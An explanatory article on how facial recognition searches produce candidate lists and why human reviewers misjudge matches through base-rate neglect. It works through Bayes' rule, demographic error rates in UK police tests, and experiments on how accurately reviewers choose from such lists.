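# Human review of facial recognition candidate lists and base-rate neglect

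## How a facial recognition search produces a candidate list

Facial recognition software measures how similar the faces in photographs are. Police use it mainly to identify unknown people. They search a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, against a database of photos of known people, called the gallery. The search usually produces a candidate list of the gallery photos most similar to the probe, normally in ranked order. A human reviewer then has to decide whether any of them shows the person in the probe image.

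The reviewer's decision is difficult because the software has picked every face on the list for its resemblance to the probe. Resemblance alone is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if an officer had come across the same face by chance, and the right person may not be on the list. Base-rate neglect is the mistake of focusing on the details of a case (here, a striking likeness) and giving too little weight to how often such matches turn out to be correct.

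### From a shop camera to a ranked list

Suppose a camera in an English shop records a thief whom none of the staff know, and a police officer saves a still from the footage. According to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a public guide from the Home office (Britain's interior ministry), the officer sends the still to a colleague trained in facial recognition, who searches it against the Police National Database. This national system holds custody images, the photos that police take of people they detain. *Summary* (2025), a Home Office digest of independent tests of the system's search algorithm, reports that the database holds about 19 million custody images and that police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 searches against them a month.

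The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides the search algorithm into three parts. The first, a detector, finds the face in the still, usually turns it upright, crops it and shrinks it to a square, typically between 112 and 256 pixels a side, which is too small to show individual hairs or skin pores. The second, a neural network, converts the square into a list of numbers called a template. These numbers have no plain meaning, unlike the 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth, that the pioneer Woodrow Bledsoe used to compare faces in the mid-1960s. Developers train the network on pairs of photos, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person yield similar templates and pictures of different people yield dissimilar ones.

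The third part, the comparator, takes two templates and computes a single number, the similarity score. The gallery photos already have templates, so the computer compares the thief's template with those and sorts the results from highest score to lowest.

That score is not a probability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of these algorithms, warns against reading it as one in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*. Each developer picks its own scale. Some use 0 to 1, others 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a given value can change from one version of a product to the next. A score of 0.92 cannot mean a 92% chance that the two photos show the same man, because the comparator works from two templates and has no information about whether the thief has ever been in custody.

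### Searches with and without a threshold

The threshold, the score below which the system drops a candidate, determines how many of the ranked photos reach the operator. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, an earlier round of NIST's tests, distinguish two ways of working. In an "investigation" the threshold is effectively zero, so the system returns the most similar photos it has, however weak the resemblance, and a person must go through them. In an "identification" the system returns only candidates at or above a set score, and often returns none.

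Airlines need a search with a score threshold at the boarding gate, where staff cannot study a page of lookalikes for each passenger. Detectives have good reason to prefer an open list, which has no threshold. In thousands of NIST's test searches, Grother and colleagues found that the correct photo ranked first but scored so low that a working threshold would have removed it. A blurred still or a photo taken many years earlier can cause such a low score. But an open list is full even when the thief is not in the gallery, so its length does not show whether he is there. If his identical twin has a custody photo in the gallery, the twin will probably rank first.

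Real systems often fall between these extremes, returning a ranked list but applying a modest cut-off to limit the reviewers' workload. Raising the cut-off removes wrong candidates but also loses some right ones. British police use a fairly strict setting for live facial recognition, which checks passers-by against a watchlist of wanted people. The Home Office reports in *Police use of facial recognition* that at this setting the algorithm picks out 89% of people on the list. With 10,000 images on the watchlist, it wrongly flags at most about one in 6,000 people who are not on it.

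All of these are one-to-many searches. Unlocking a phone or passing an airport passport gate is a one-to-one check, in which the system compares a face with a single stored photo and accepts or refuses it. The underlying comparison is often the same, but a one-to-many search repeats it for every stored photo. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* reports results from late 2026 in which the best algorithms failed to match two mugshots of the same person only 0.20% of the time, at a threshold that allowed one false match per 100,000 comparisons. That false match rate is low enough for a single check, but if it held across 19 million custody images, each search would produce about 190 false matches.

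Grother and colleagues calculated how reliable each comparison must be for only one in 400 searches for someone not in the gallery to produce a false candidate. For a gallery of 12 million people and 26.1 million photos, they found that the system could make only about one error in 10 billion comparisons.

### How accurate the best algorithms are

NIST measures one-to-many accuracy with two error rates. Among searches for people in the gallery, the miss rate is the share that fail to return the right photo at or above the threshold. Among searches for people not in the gallery, the false-positive rate is the share that return any photo at or above the threshold. A developer could improve either rate by letting the other get worse, so NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce a false-positive rate of 0.3% and then compares the miss rates.

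On clean photos the leaders hardly miss. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale*, on results from August 2026, gives these figures for an algorithm from the company Idemia, the front-runner on mugshots:

| Search | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Mugshot against 1.6 million mugshots | 0.05% |
| Webcam photo against mugshots | 0.55% |
| Kiosk photo against visa photos | 4.74% |
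| Side view against mugshots | 7.50% |

The same software that misses one person in 2,000 on mugshots misses about one in 13 when the face is side-on. Idemia still led on mugshots in NIST's September round, although a newcomer, TrueSight Laboratories, also recorded a miss rate of 0.05% against 1.6 million people.

Typical algorithms are less accurate than the best ones, and they lose more accuracy as the gallery grows. According to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, the median miss rate in the September results was 0.61% with 640,000 people in the gallery, 2.58% with six million and 10.34% with 12 million. A police force therefore needs the figure for its own algorithm and gallery size, rather than a general claim that "facial recognition" is 99.9% accurate. NIST published another update in October, then closed the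 test for a month and planned to reopen it on November 30 with new sets of photos, according to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules*.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm used to search the UK's Police National Database. When the right person was in the gallery, the algorithm returned them in over 99% of searches at the setting police used. In some circumstances, it returned wrong candidates more often for some demographic groups than for others. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm.

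Casework is harder than these tests. NIST's mugshots come mostly from sessions where the subject faced the camera and an attendant was present. The shop's camera looked down from a corner of the ceiling on a moving man, possibly wearing a cap. The National Academies write that accuracy "falls off sharply" without cooperative subjects and standard conditions. The size of the drop is hard to measure because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out, researchers have no large collections of photos taken in bad conditions with known identities. The kiosk and side-view figures show that accuracy falls, but even kiosk photos are easier to match than much surveillance footage. Working databases also contain rotated pictures, pictures of two people and clerical mistakes, which NIST designed its mugshot trials to keep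 to a minimum.

The benchmark also makes casework look more accurate than it is for a reason unrelated to image quality. A miss rate of 0.05% is measured with a threshold that suppresses nearly all false candidates. An investigative search has no such threshold, so it misses even fewer people who are in the gallery, but every search for someone who is not returns a page of wrong faces that the reviewer has to sort out.

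### Who looks at the list

After a search of the Police National Database, the operator who ran it compares the returned photos with the still from the shop and decides whether any of them is a possible match. If one is, the operator passes it to the investigating officer, who compares the faces again and weighs the match against the other evidence in the case, such as a witness, a car, or a phone that was somewhere else at the time. The officer makes this second check knowing that a colleague has already found a possible match.

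Under the Home Office rules in *Summary*, a search result is intelligence, not evidence, and investigators must look for corroboration before they act on it. The operator concludes only that the candidate may be the person sought and should be investigated, which American police call an investigative lead. The investigating officer then judges, on all the evidence, whether there are grounds for an arrest.

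People who compare faces professionally also differ in skill, and specialists divide them into two groups. Facial reviewers have fairly little training and make quick checks that produce at most a lead. Facial examiners have trained for a long time, compare two images feature by feature, and may testify in court about the result. Examiners prefer large, sharp photos because small details can rule a person out. A mole that is plain in one photo and absent from the other may be enough to do so, but the recognition algorithm often misses such a detail because it works from a shrunken square image. Both groups make mistakes, but at different rates.

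### What can go right and wrong

The correct decision depends on whether the candidate list contains the person in the probe image, which the reviewer does not know. A list that contains that person is called target-present. A list is target-absent if the person is not in the gallery or if the algorithm failed to return their photo. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, the software company Neurotechnology's account of NIST's test, describes the reviewer's task as finding the right photo if it is there and rejecting every candidate if it is not.

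| | Picks the person sought | Picks someone else | Picks nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-present list | Right choice | Wrong choice | Miss |
| Target-absent list | Not possible | Wrong choice | Correct rejection |

A miss leaves a thief unidentified, while a wrong choice sends the investigation towards someone who merely looks like the thief. If the thief is not on the candidate list, any choice is wrong. The British figure of over 99% does not show how often this happens, because it covers only searches in which the person was in the gallery and so excludes searches for a thief with no custody photo.

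What the reviewer would need is the base rate: how often lists of this kind contain the person sought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police run 100 searches, that each returns ten candidates, and that 40 of the 100 lists are target-present. The base rate is 40%. Among the 1,000 candidates there are 40 right ones, so a candidate picked at random has a 4% chance of being the person sought before anyone compares the faces. That starting figure is the prior probability. (In practice the candidate at the top of a list deserves a higher prior than the one at the bottom.)

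Suppose a very good reviewer looks at the candidates one by one, recognises the right person every time, and mistakes a wrong person for the right one only once in 20. The reviewer will accept the 40 correct candidates but also 48 of the 960 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted faces will belong to somebody else. The reviewer may well commit base-rate neglect by assuming that each match is almost certainly correct because they are rarely fooled.

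## How likely it is that a chosen candidate is the right person

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that a face the reviewer accepts is the right one. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the two photos show the same person than if they show different people. Here the evidence is the reviewer's acceptance of a candidate. In the example of 40 right candidates and 960 wrong ones, the odds that any one candidate is right start at 1 to 24. The reviewer accepts every right candidate and 5% of the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 20. Multiplying the starting odds by 20 gives odds of 20 to 24, or a probability of 45%.

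A likelihood ratio of 20 is fairly strong evidence. It would raise even odds to a probability of about 95%, but it raises odds of 1 to 24 to a probability of only about 45%.

### The same rule in counts

Because reviewers usually choose from a whole list, counting searches is easier than multiplying odds. In this illustration, police run 1,000 searches. The offender is in the gallery in 300 of them and on the candidate list in 270, which leaves 730 lists without the offender. When the offender is on the list, the reviewer picks the offender 60% of the time, a wrong person 20% of the time, and nobody 20% of the time. When the offender is not on the list, the reviewer picks someone 40% of the time. The second column shows the results for the same algorithm and reviewer when the offender is in the gallery in 800 searches.

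| | Offender in gallery 300 times | Offender in gallery 800 times |
|---|---|---|
| Target-present lists | 270 | 720 |
| Target-absent lists | 730 | 280 |
| Right choices | 162 | 432 |
| Wrong choices from target-present lists | 54 | 144 |
| Wrong choices from target-absent lists | 292 | 112 |
| All choices | 508 | 688 |
| Share of choices that are right | 32% | 63% |

A chosen candidate is about twice as likely to be the right person in the second column as in the first, although the reviewer is equally skilled in both. In the first column, 292 of the 346 wrong choices come from lists that don't include the right person.

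The odds form shows why a choice is only weak evidence that the offender is on the list. This reviewer picks someone from 80% of target-present lists and 40% of target-absent ones, so the likelihood ratio is only 2. A more cautious reviewer would be right more often. If the reviewer picked someone from only 10% of target-absent lists, and nothing else changed, 162 of 289 choices would be right, or 56%. How often real reviewers choose from such lists has to be measured by experiment, but the base rate matters for any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes.

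### What sets the prior

The prior depends heavily on whose photos the gallery holds. The Police National Database probably includes a burglar with a long record but not a first-time shoplifter. Some American searches also cover driving licence photos, so the gallery includes most adult drivers. This makes the offender more likely to be in it, but also adds many people who have never had anything to do with the police.

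Geography affects the probability for an individual candidate more than for the list as a whole. After a theft in Leeds, a candidate who lives two streets away should have a higher prior probability than one who lives in Cornwall. An investigator may use that fact, but only once. If the reviewer lets the address influence the face comparison, and the investigating officer then treats the address as separate support for the match, they have counted the same fact twice.

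Old photos lower the chance that an offender who is in the gallery will appear on the candidate list. NIST (2019) attributed most of the errors that good algorithms still made to ageing over many years, facial injury and poor images. Keeping old photos also adds possible lookalikes to the gallery. Inspectors found that British custody images which police should have deleted were still searchable, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

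The base rate also depends on why officers run the search. If they first show the still to colleagues and use the software only when nobody recognises the man, the colleagues will already have named many of the regular offenders, and a larger share of the remaining searches will be for people with no custody photo. A force that searches every image on the first day includes those regular offenders in its searches and so has a higher base rate. Repeating a failed search in one gallery after another creates a new chance each time for a lookalike to turn up.

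A base rate from one kind of police work may not hold for another. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that British forces run facial recognition searches in cases as minor as mail theft and anti-social behaviour. Few forces could supply a base rate of their own, as inspectors found that they often lacked the records to tell how effectively they were using the technology.

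### Why larger galleries produce closer lookalikes

Each additional photo gives chance another opportunity to produce a face like the offender's. If a random stranger has probability p of reaching a certain similarity score, the probability that at least one of N strangers reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Take a likeness so close that only one stranger in a million has it. A gallery of 10,000 strangers has a 1% chance of containing such a face. With a million strangers the chance is 63%, and a gallery of 19 million would contain about 19 such faces. (The formula treats the strangers as unrelated to the offender. Brothers and cousins make things worse.)

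The algorithm then puts those faces at the top of the list. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) shows that the best wrong match from a gallery tends to score higher than a random pair of photos of different people.

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, measured how similar the best wrong match is at different gallery sizes. They took eight men from a collection of American mugshots and searched for them in galleries that left out their own photos. On a scale where 1 means identical templates, the top candidate's average similarity was 0.18 with 500 images, 0.25 with 5,000 and 0.41 with 24,000. The sample was small, and only the difference between the smallest and largest galleries was statistically clear. But NIST, which ran 331,254 searches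 for people who were not in galleries of 1.6 million and 12 million, also noted that larger galleries tend to give higher scores.

Argueta and colleagues cite a 2024 study, led by Gabriella Pangelinan, in which the scores of wrong candidates rose as the gallery grew while the scores of right ones hardly changed. A larger gallery therefore narrows the gap between the offender's score and the best lookalike's. The number of people in the gallery from the offender's own demographic group matters most. Adding a million men, for example, makes it harder to identify a man but makes almost no difference to a search for a woman.

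Close lookalikes are common even in fairly small collections. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) used a neural network to compare 15,455 unrelated people with one another. By the network's measure, 6,153 of them, or 40%, had at least one lookalike as similar as an average pair of identical twins. At a much stricter threshold, only 228 had one.

A larger gallery is also more likely to contain the offender, so it does not always make a choice less reliable. Suppose a larger gallery contains the offender in 400 of the 1,000 searches instead of 300, but its closer lookalikes lead the reviewer to choose someone from 60% of target-absent lists instead of 40%. Then 216 of the 672 choices are right, which is 32% again. The police identify 54 more offenders and also pick 110 more wrong people.

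### Why a score of "85 percent" is not an 85% chance

A score's strength as evidence depends on how often the top candidate scores that high when the person is in the gallery, compared with when the person is not. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the full report on its test of the algorithm used by the Police National Database, allows a rough calculation. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, most of them actors, extras and police cadets. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's reference photo in a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photos, and 3,914 searches with that photo left out. The table groups the results by score band. The last column assumes, as in the example above, that the person is in the gallery in 300 of every 1,000 searches.

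| Top candidate's score | Searches for people in the gallery | Searches for people not in the gallery | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the person is in the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 91.9% | 0.0% | very large | close to 100% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 5.5% | 0.2% | about 28 | 92% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1.6% | 2.5% | about 0.6 | 22% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.5% | 10.4% | about 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.3% | 19.5% | about 0.015 | under 1% |

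On these photos, a score of 0.72 is strong evidence that the person is not in the gallery, because someone who was there would nearly always have scored higher. The chance that the candidate is the right person is 22% for scores just below 0.85 and 92% for scores just above it. That chance also depends on how often the person is in the gallery. If they were there 800 times in 1,000, a score between 0.80 and 0.85 would mean a chance of about 72%. Some of these figures are based on about ten searches, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact values.

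Nobody should apply the table to a still from a shop camera, because the volunteers' photos were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, set a threshold on good mugshots and then blurred or shrank the probe images. In the worst conditions, fewer than 2% of the people in the gallery still cleared it. So the right man may well score 0.72 if the still is poor. A useful likelihood ratio for casework has to come from photos as bad as the one in hand, searched against a gallery of similar size.

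The researchers' own method does not use scores. They ran each search through ten versions of one algorithm and checked whether all ten put the same person first. The right person should keep coming first, while different versions should favour different lookalikes. In a gallery of 12,926 people with one photo each, all ten versions agreed in 99.9% of searches with good photos of people in the gallery, and in 5.7% of searches for people who were not. When the researchers shrank the search photos until the eyes were about five pixels apart, the figures fell to 27.7% and 1.9%. Agreement therefore had a similar likelihood ratio in both cases, about 18 for the good photos and 15 for the very bad ones. If the chance that the person is in the gallery starts at 300 in 1,000, agreement would raise it to nearly 90% in either case.

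That is promising, but it has limits. All the photos were mugshots of Black men, and the blur was artificial. The ten versions had the same design and training photos, so they might all pick the same lookalike. A gallery of 19 million also contains far better lookalikes than one of 13,000. Most of the poor-quality searches for people who were in the gallery also produced no agreement, so an investigator who acted only on unanimous results would lose many good leads.

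### How the British error rates vary, and the threshold that police raised and lowered

The National Physical Laboratory also broke down its results by the ethnic group, sex and age of the person searched for. These are the shares of searches for people not in the gallery that nonetheless returned someone at or above each threshold:

| Person searched for | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
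| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Everyone | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |

The gallery held about 30,000 photos of each sex in each of the three ethnic groups, so a surplus of Black women's photos cannot explain why searches for Black women went wrong so often. At a threshold of 0.80, the difference between white people and the other two groups was statistically significant, but the difference between Asian and Black people was not. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their rate of 9.9% is uncertain by several percentage points either way. At the same threshold, the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

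The same score is therefore stronger evidence for some groups than for others. If 300 of every 1,000 people searched for are in the gallery, a top score between 0.80 and 0.85 implies a roughly 95% chance that a white person is in the gallery, though that figure rests on very few false positives. For a Black woman, a score in that range implies a chance of about 6%. A reviewer who treats all scores of 0.82 alike will be far too confident in matches for some groups.

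False matches harm people whose photos are in the gallery, usually those in the same demographic group as the person in the probe. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up 29% of the false top candidates, compared with about 69% of arrests, while Asian men would make up 27% of the false top candidates, compared with 7% of arrests.

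Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the differences between groups, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Biometric Update, summarising the inspectors' report, dates both the notice to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024.

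The fall from 56% to 14% is not enough to tell whether the lost matches were leads or mistakes. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about seven correct matches in every hundred, so most of the matches police lost might have been false. But real stills are worse than the volunteers' photos, and correct candidates from poor stills would also have fallen below the higher threshold. The inspectors concluded that the change reduced both false positives and successful matches. To find the proportions, police would have had to follow up the candidates that the higher threshold removed and count how many were the person sought.

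The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office gives a success rate of over 99% for people in the gallery. On the laboratory's figures, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. According to the department's *Summary* of tests on the replacement algorithm, some settings can combine high accuracy with no significant demographic variation.

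### One set of errors, two percentages

A false-positive rate of 2.7% means that 2.7% of searches for people who are not in the gallery return a candidate. A detective needs a different figure, the share of returned candidates who are the wrong person. If detectives searched for 1,000 people and 300 were in the gallery, the algorithm at the 0.80 threshold would find about 297 of them and return false candidates in about 19 of the other 700 searches, so about 6% of the results would be wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 were in the gallery, about 34% would be wrong.

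The prosecutor's fallacy, or transposing the conditional, is confusing the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. In a Californian robbery trial in the 1960s, the prosecutor argued that a couple fitting the witnesses' description would be extremely rare, and asked the jury to treat that rarity as the chance that the defendants were innocent. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction. In a large enough city, even a very rare description may fit more than one couple, just as a large gallery may include more than one man who looks like the thief.

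Western Australia's trial of live facial recognition in 2026 shows how much the choice of denominator matters. This was a watchlist system, like the live facial recognition that British police use, and it did not produce candidate lists for unknown offenders. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* gives the interim figures, and the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final ones, after the trial ended on October 31:

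| | Interim | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,000 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The force presented wrong alerts as a percentage of faces scanned, as a sign of high accuracy. That percentage is a fair measure of the risk to someone walking past the cameras. An officer looking at an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which is one in 32. Scanning another million people without an alert would nearly halve the percentage of faces wrongly flagged but would not change the share of alerts that are wrong.

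Even so, 97% of the alerts were right, although very few passers-by were on the list. The 283 correct alerts amount to about one face in 4,900. If the cameras missed nobody on the list, an alert had a likelihood ratio of about 153,000, which is strong enough evidence to turn prior odds of 1 to 4,900 into odds of about 31 to 1. A candidate list drawn up without a strict threshold provides no comparable evidence, and when the thief is unknown, the officer has nobody present whose identity would settle whether the match is right.

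### Does searching a database weaken a match?

Statisticians have argued over this question since police began searching DNA databases. Suppose that any of ten million people could have left a DNA sample at a crime scene, and that an innocent person has a one-in-a-million chance of matching it. Police search a database that holds one million of these people and find exactly one match.

The Danish statistician Anders Stockmarr argued that the search weakens the evidence. In a million comparisons with innocent people, police should expect one match by luck, so finding one is weak evidence. On this view, the hypothesis to test is that the source is somewhere in the database, because police had no particular suspect before the search. A single match is then equally likely whether or not the source is in the database, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

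David Balding, a statistician who works on DNA evidence, took the opposite view. He argued that the question for a court is whether this particular suspect is the source of the DNA. An innocent man would have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so the likelihood ratio against the suspect is a million however police found him. The search also ruled out the other 999,999 people in the database, so the case against him is, if anything, slightly stronger than if police had tested him alone.

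The two arguments give the same probability, 10%, that the man is the source. Stockmarr's hypothesis starts with odds of 1 to 9, because a tenth of the possible sources are in the database, and a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves those odds unchanged. Balding's approach starts with the man as one of ten million possible sources. Nine million others remain after the search, and multiplying odds of 1 to nine million by a million gives 1 to 9 again. If police had tested only him, with no other reason to suspect him, the probability would have been about 9%.

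Balding is right that a search does not weaken the evidence against the person it finds, but Stockmarr is also right that a match found by trawling deserves suspicion. It is a mistake to combine a likelihood ratio of a million with the prior probability appropriate to a suspect against whom police already hold other evidence, because someone connected to the crime only by the search has a very low prior probability of being the right person.

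The DNA model suits face searches poorly, and most of the differences call for more caution. A DNA search rules out the people who do not match, which slightly raises the probability that the person who does match is the right one. A face search only ranks the others lower, and the right person may be among them, so most of that small gain is lost. Face comparison also has no fixed match probability like DNA's one in a million. A reviewer who rarely confuses two random strangers may often confuse the offender with the best lookalike out of 19 million, and the calculation should use the second error rate.

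Independent evidence can quickly raise a low probability. If a match leaves a man with a 10% chance of being the thief, and phone records then place him at the shop at the minute of the theft, when only one innocent man in 100 would have been there, the odds that he is the thief rise from 1:9 to about 11:1. He is now 92% likely to be the thief, mostly because of the phone records.

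## How often reviewers choose correctly from a list

The worked example in the previous section used invented rates for how often a reviewer picks the right person or a wrong one. Psychologists have measured real rates in a few experiments. Most participants did badly, even with sharp photos, and in the best-known experiment, staff who checked such lists every day did no better than students.

### Passport officers and lists of eight

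That experiment took place at the Australian Passport Office, where staff use facial recognition to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. The software compares each applicant's photo with existing passport photos and returns the most similar faces, and an officer checks whether any of them is the applicant. Officers make about 60 of these checks a day.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, recreated the task with real passport photos. For each applicant, the passport office's software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport holders. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an earlier photo of the applicant, making those lists target-present. They shuffled the faces and gave people 18 seconds to pick one or say the applicant was not there.

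A group of 48 students and members of the public judged 47.6% of the lists correctly. The 24 facial reviewers, passport staff with limited training, scored 48.1%. The seven facial examiners, who investigate suspected fraud and in some cases testify in court, scored 69.1%. With so few examiners, the true average for staff like them could be from the low 50s to the mid-80s.

Someone who answered "nobody" every time would have scored 50%, so overall accuracy is a crude measure, and the types of mistakes people made matter more. On target-absent lists, the examiners' error rate was 25 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. On target-present lists, the examiners found the applicant 18 points more often and picked a wrong person 20 points less often, but they wrongly answered "nobody" about as often as everyone else.

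A reviewer can always avoid wrong choices by adopting a stricter response criterion, which means demanding more resemblance before saying "same person", but this leads to more missed matches. The examiners made fewer wrong choices without missing more matches, so they must have been better at telling similar faces apart.

These results allow a rough estimate of how often a choice would be right. White and colleagues report comparable error rates on lists with and without the applicant, so the facial reviewers probably picked someone from about half of the lists without the applicant. In the earlier example, 270 of 1,000 lists included the offender. At the reviewers' rates, police would get about 130 right choices from those lists and about 380 wrong ones from the other 730 alone, so at most a quarter of all choices would be right. At the examiners' rates, the share would be at most 47%.

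The time limit probably does not explain the poor scores of untrained people. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of list, 36 students had no time limit. They spent about ten seconds on each list and got 45.1% right when the applicant was an adult and 39.0% when the applicant was a child. Children's faces change quickly, and the children's two photos were about six years apart on average, compared with nearly ten years for the adults.

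Ageing cannot explain the errors on target-absent lists, because those lists contained no older photo of the applicant. White and colleagues attribute these errors to the software's ability to find lookalikes. In a 1999 experiment led by Vicki Bruce, researchers compiled lists of ten young men from a much smaller collection, using photos taken minutes apart. People made errors on only about 30% of those lists.

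The software in the passport experiment is now obsolete. In NIST's tests at the time, it placed the right face among the top eight in about 90% of searches of 1.6 million mugshots, and newer algorithms do far better. The experiment is still the best evidence on how people handle a short list of sharp photos, but its exact percentages were measured on lists from the older algorithm.

### Longer lists and better algorithms

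Police often work from longer lists. The Italian police system always returns 50 candidates, and South Wales Police used lists of 200 in an early trial. According to Argueta and colleagues, the list that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit had 243 faces, and the examiner picked the ninth.

Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested novices and experienced reviewers on lists of 10, 50 or 100 faces. With 100 faces, both groups picked the wrong person more often and the right person less often. They were also slower and less confident.

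Correct answers tended to come quickly. If people did not find a match quickly, they seemed to fall back on guessing, and those guesses were often wrong. A candidate whom a reviewer settles on after a long and fruitless search therefore deserves less trust than one who stood out at once. (Easy faces are also quicker to match, so telling reviewers to hurry would not make them more accurate.)

A shorter list may leave out the right person. Noyes and Hill report in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching* that when an operator found a possible match in the South Wales trial of late 2017 and early 2018, that candidate was ranked first 60% of the time and in the top ten 90% of the time. A list of ten would therefore have missed one in ten of those possible matches. Nobody knows how many of them were correct, so some of the missed ones may have been mistakes.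 Modern algorithms rank the right person first more often, so a short list should now miss fewer correct matches.

The layout of the list may also matter. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, showed 180 untrained people lists of 50 faces, modelled on the Italian system. When the person sought was absent from the list, people who saw several faces together in a grid made fewer wrong choices than people who saw four in a column or one at a time. Participants first had five seconds to memorise the target face, although they could call it up again beside any candidate. The experiment therefore partly tested memory, which a police reviewer with the probe image on screen does not need.

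Better software can make the reviewer's job harder. Argueta and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Clothier and colleagues, who compared how people performed on lists from an older algorithm and from a newer one based on deep learning. With the newer algorithm's lists, people picked the right person less often when that person was on the list, and rejected the whole list less often when the person was not on it.

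This is probably because a weak algorithm makes mistakes that a person can see. It may rank a man highly because his photo has the same lighting or head angle as the probe, and the reviewer dismisses him at a glance. A strong algorithm is less affected by lighting and pose, so the wrong faces it returns belong to people who look like the offender.

A better algorithm also puts the offender on the list more often, so the total number of correct choices can rise or fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old algorithm lists the offender in 80 of 100 searches and the reviewer picks the offender from 60% of those lists, which gives 48 correct choices. If a new algorithm lists the offender in 98 searches but the reviewer picks the offender from only 50% of those lists, the total is 49. The offender appears on 18 more lists, but the reviewer makes only one more correct choice. When the offender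 is not in the gallery, the new algorithm only makes the wrong faces on the list more convincing.

A larger pool of similar people may have the same effect. In the passport experiment, people judged 52.3% of lists correctly when the applicant was not white and 48.1% when the applicant was white. Earlier studies had usually found that people make more errors on faces of a different ethnicity from their own. White and colleagues suggest that the software found closer lookalikes for white applicants because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white. They had not set out to test this, and the difference is small, but the result fits the previous section's finding that the number of people in the gallery from the offender's own demographic group matters most.

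### False matches from four commercial algorithms

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on modern lookalikes. The experiment used pairs of faces to test whether people can catch the mistakes of current commercial software. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on good, passport-style photos of about 2,000 people, making nearly nine million comparisons between different people, and looked for the pairs each algorithm scored highest.

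Because each algorithm has its own scale, the researchers grouped the pairs by how rarely two strangers would score as high. Between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers would reach the scores in the least similar group, compared with one in 100,000 to one in a million for the most similar group. A system with a stricter threshold would let through only the closer lookalikes. From each group, the researchers took each algorithm's three highest-scoring pairs, leaving out twins.

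They then recruited 801 people with no training in comparing faces. Each person saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person on different days. Participants had no time limit and rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain the people were different to certain they were the same. The last column below counts any answer that leaned towards "same", and the middle figure comes from the published measures of sensitivity.

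| How rare the resemblance was among strangers | Reviewers who wrongly said "same" |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% |

Untrained people recognized about four in five of the closest lookalikes as different people. They did worse on pairs that showed the same person, accepting only 67% as matches. This may be partly because three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, so participants may have come to expect that answer.

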